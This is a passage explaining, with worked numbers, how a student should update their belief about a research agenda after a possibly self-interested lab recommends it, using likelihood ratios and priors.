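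If the lab is more selective than the student thinks, and would recommend a poor agenda with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 3. The student should then raise their probability that the agenda is worth pursuing from 30 to 56 per cent. A student who ignores the lab's recommendation stays at 30 per cent and may turn down work that was more likely than not to be worth doing.

Counting the lab's praise against the agenda would be a worse mistake. That would make sense only if the lab were more likely to praise agendas that don't deserve it than ones that do. A lab might do this if it kept its best ideas secret and publicised the rest, for example, but a need for recruits gives it no reason to prefer bad research. A hiring incentive can bring the likelihood ratio down towards 1, so the reader's estimate should fall back towards the prior, but not below it.
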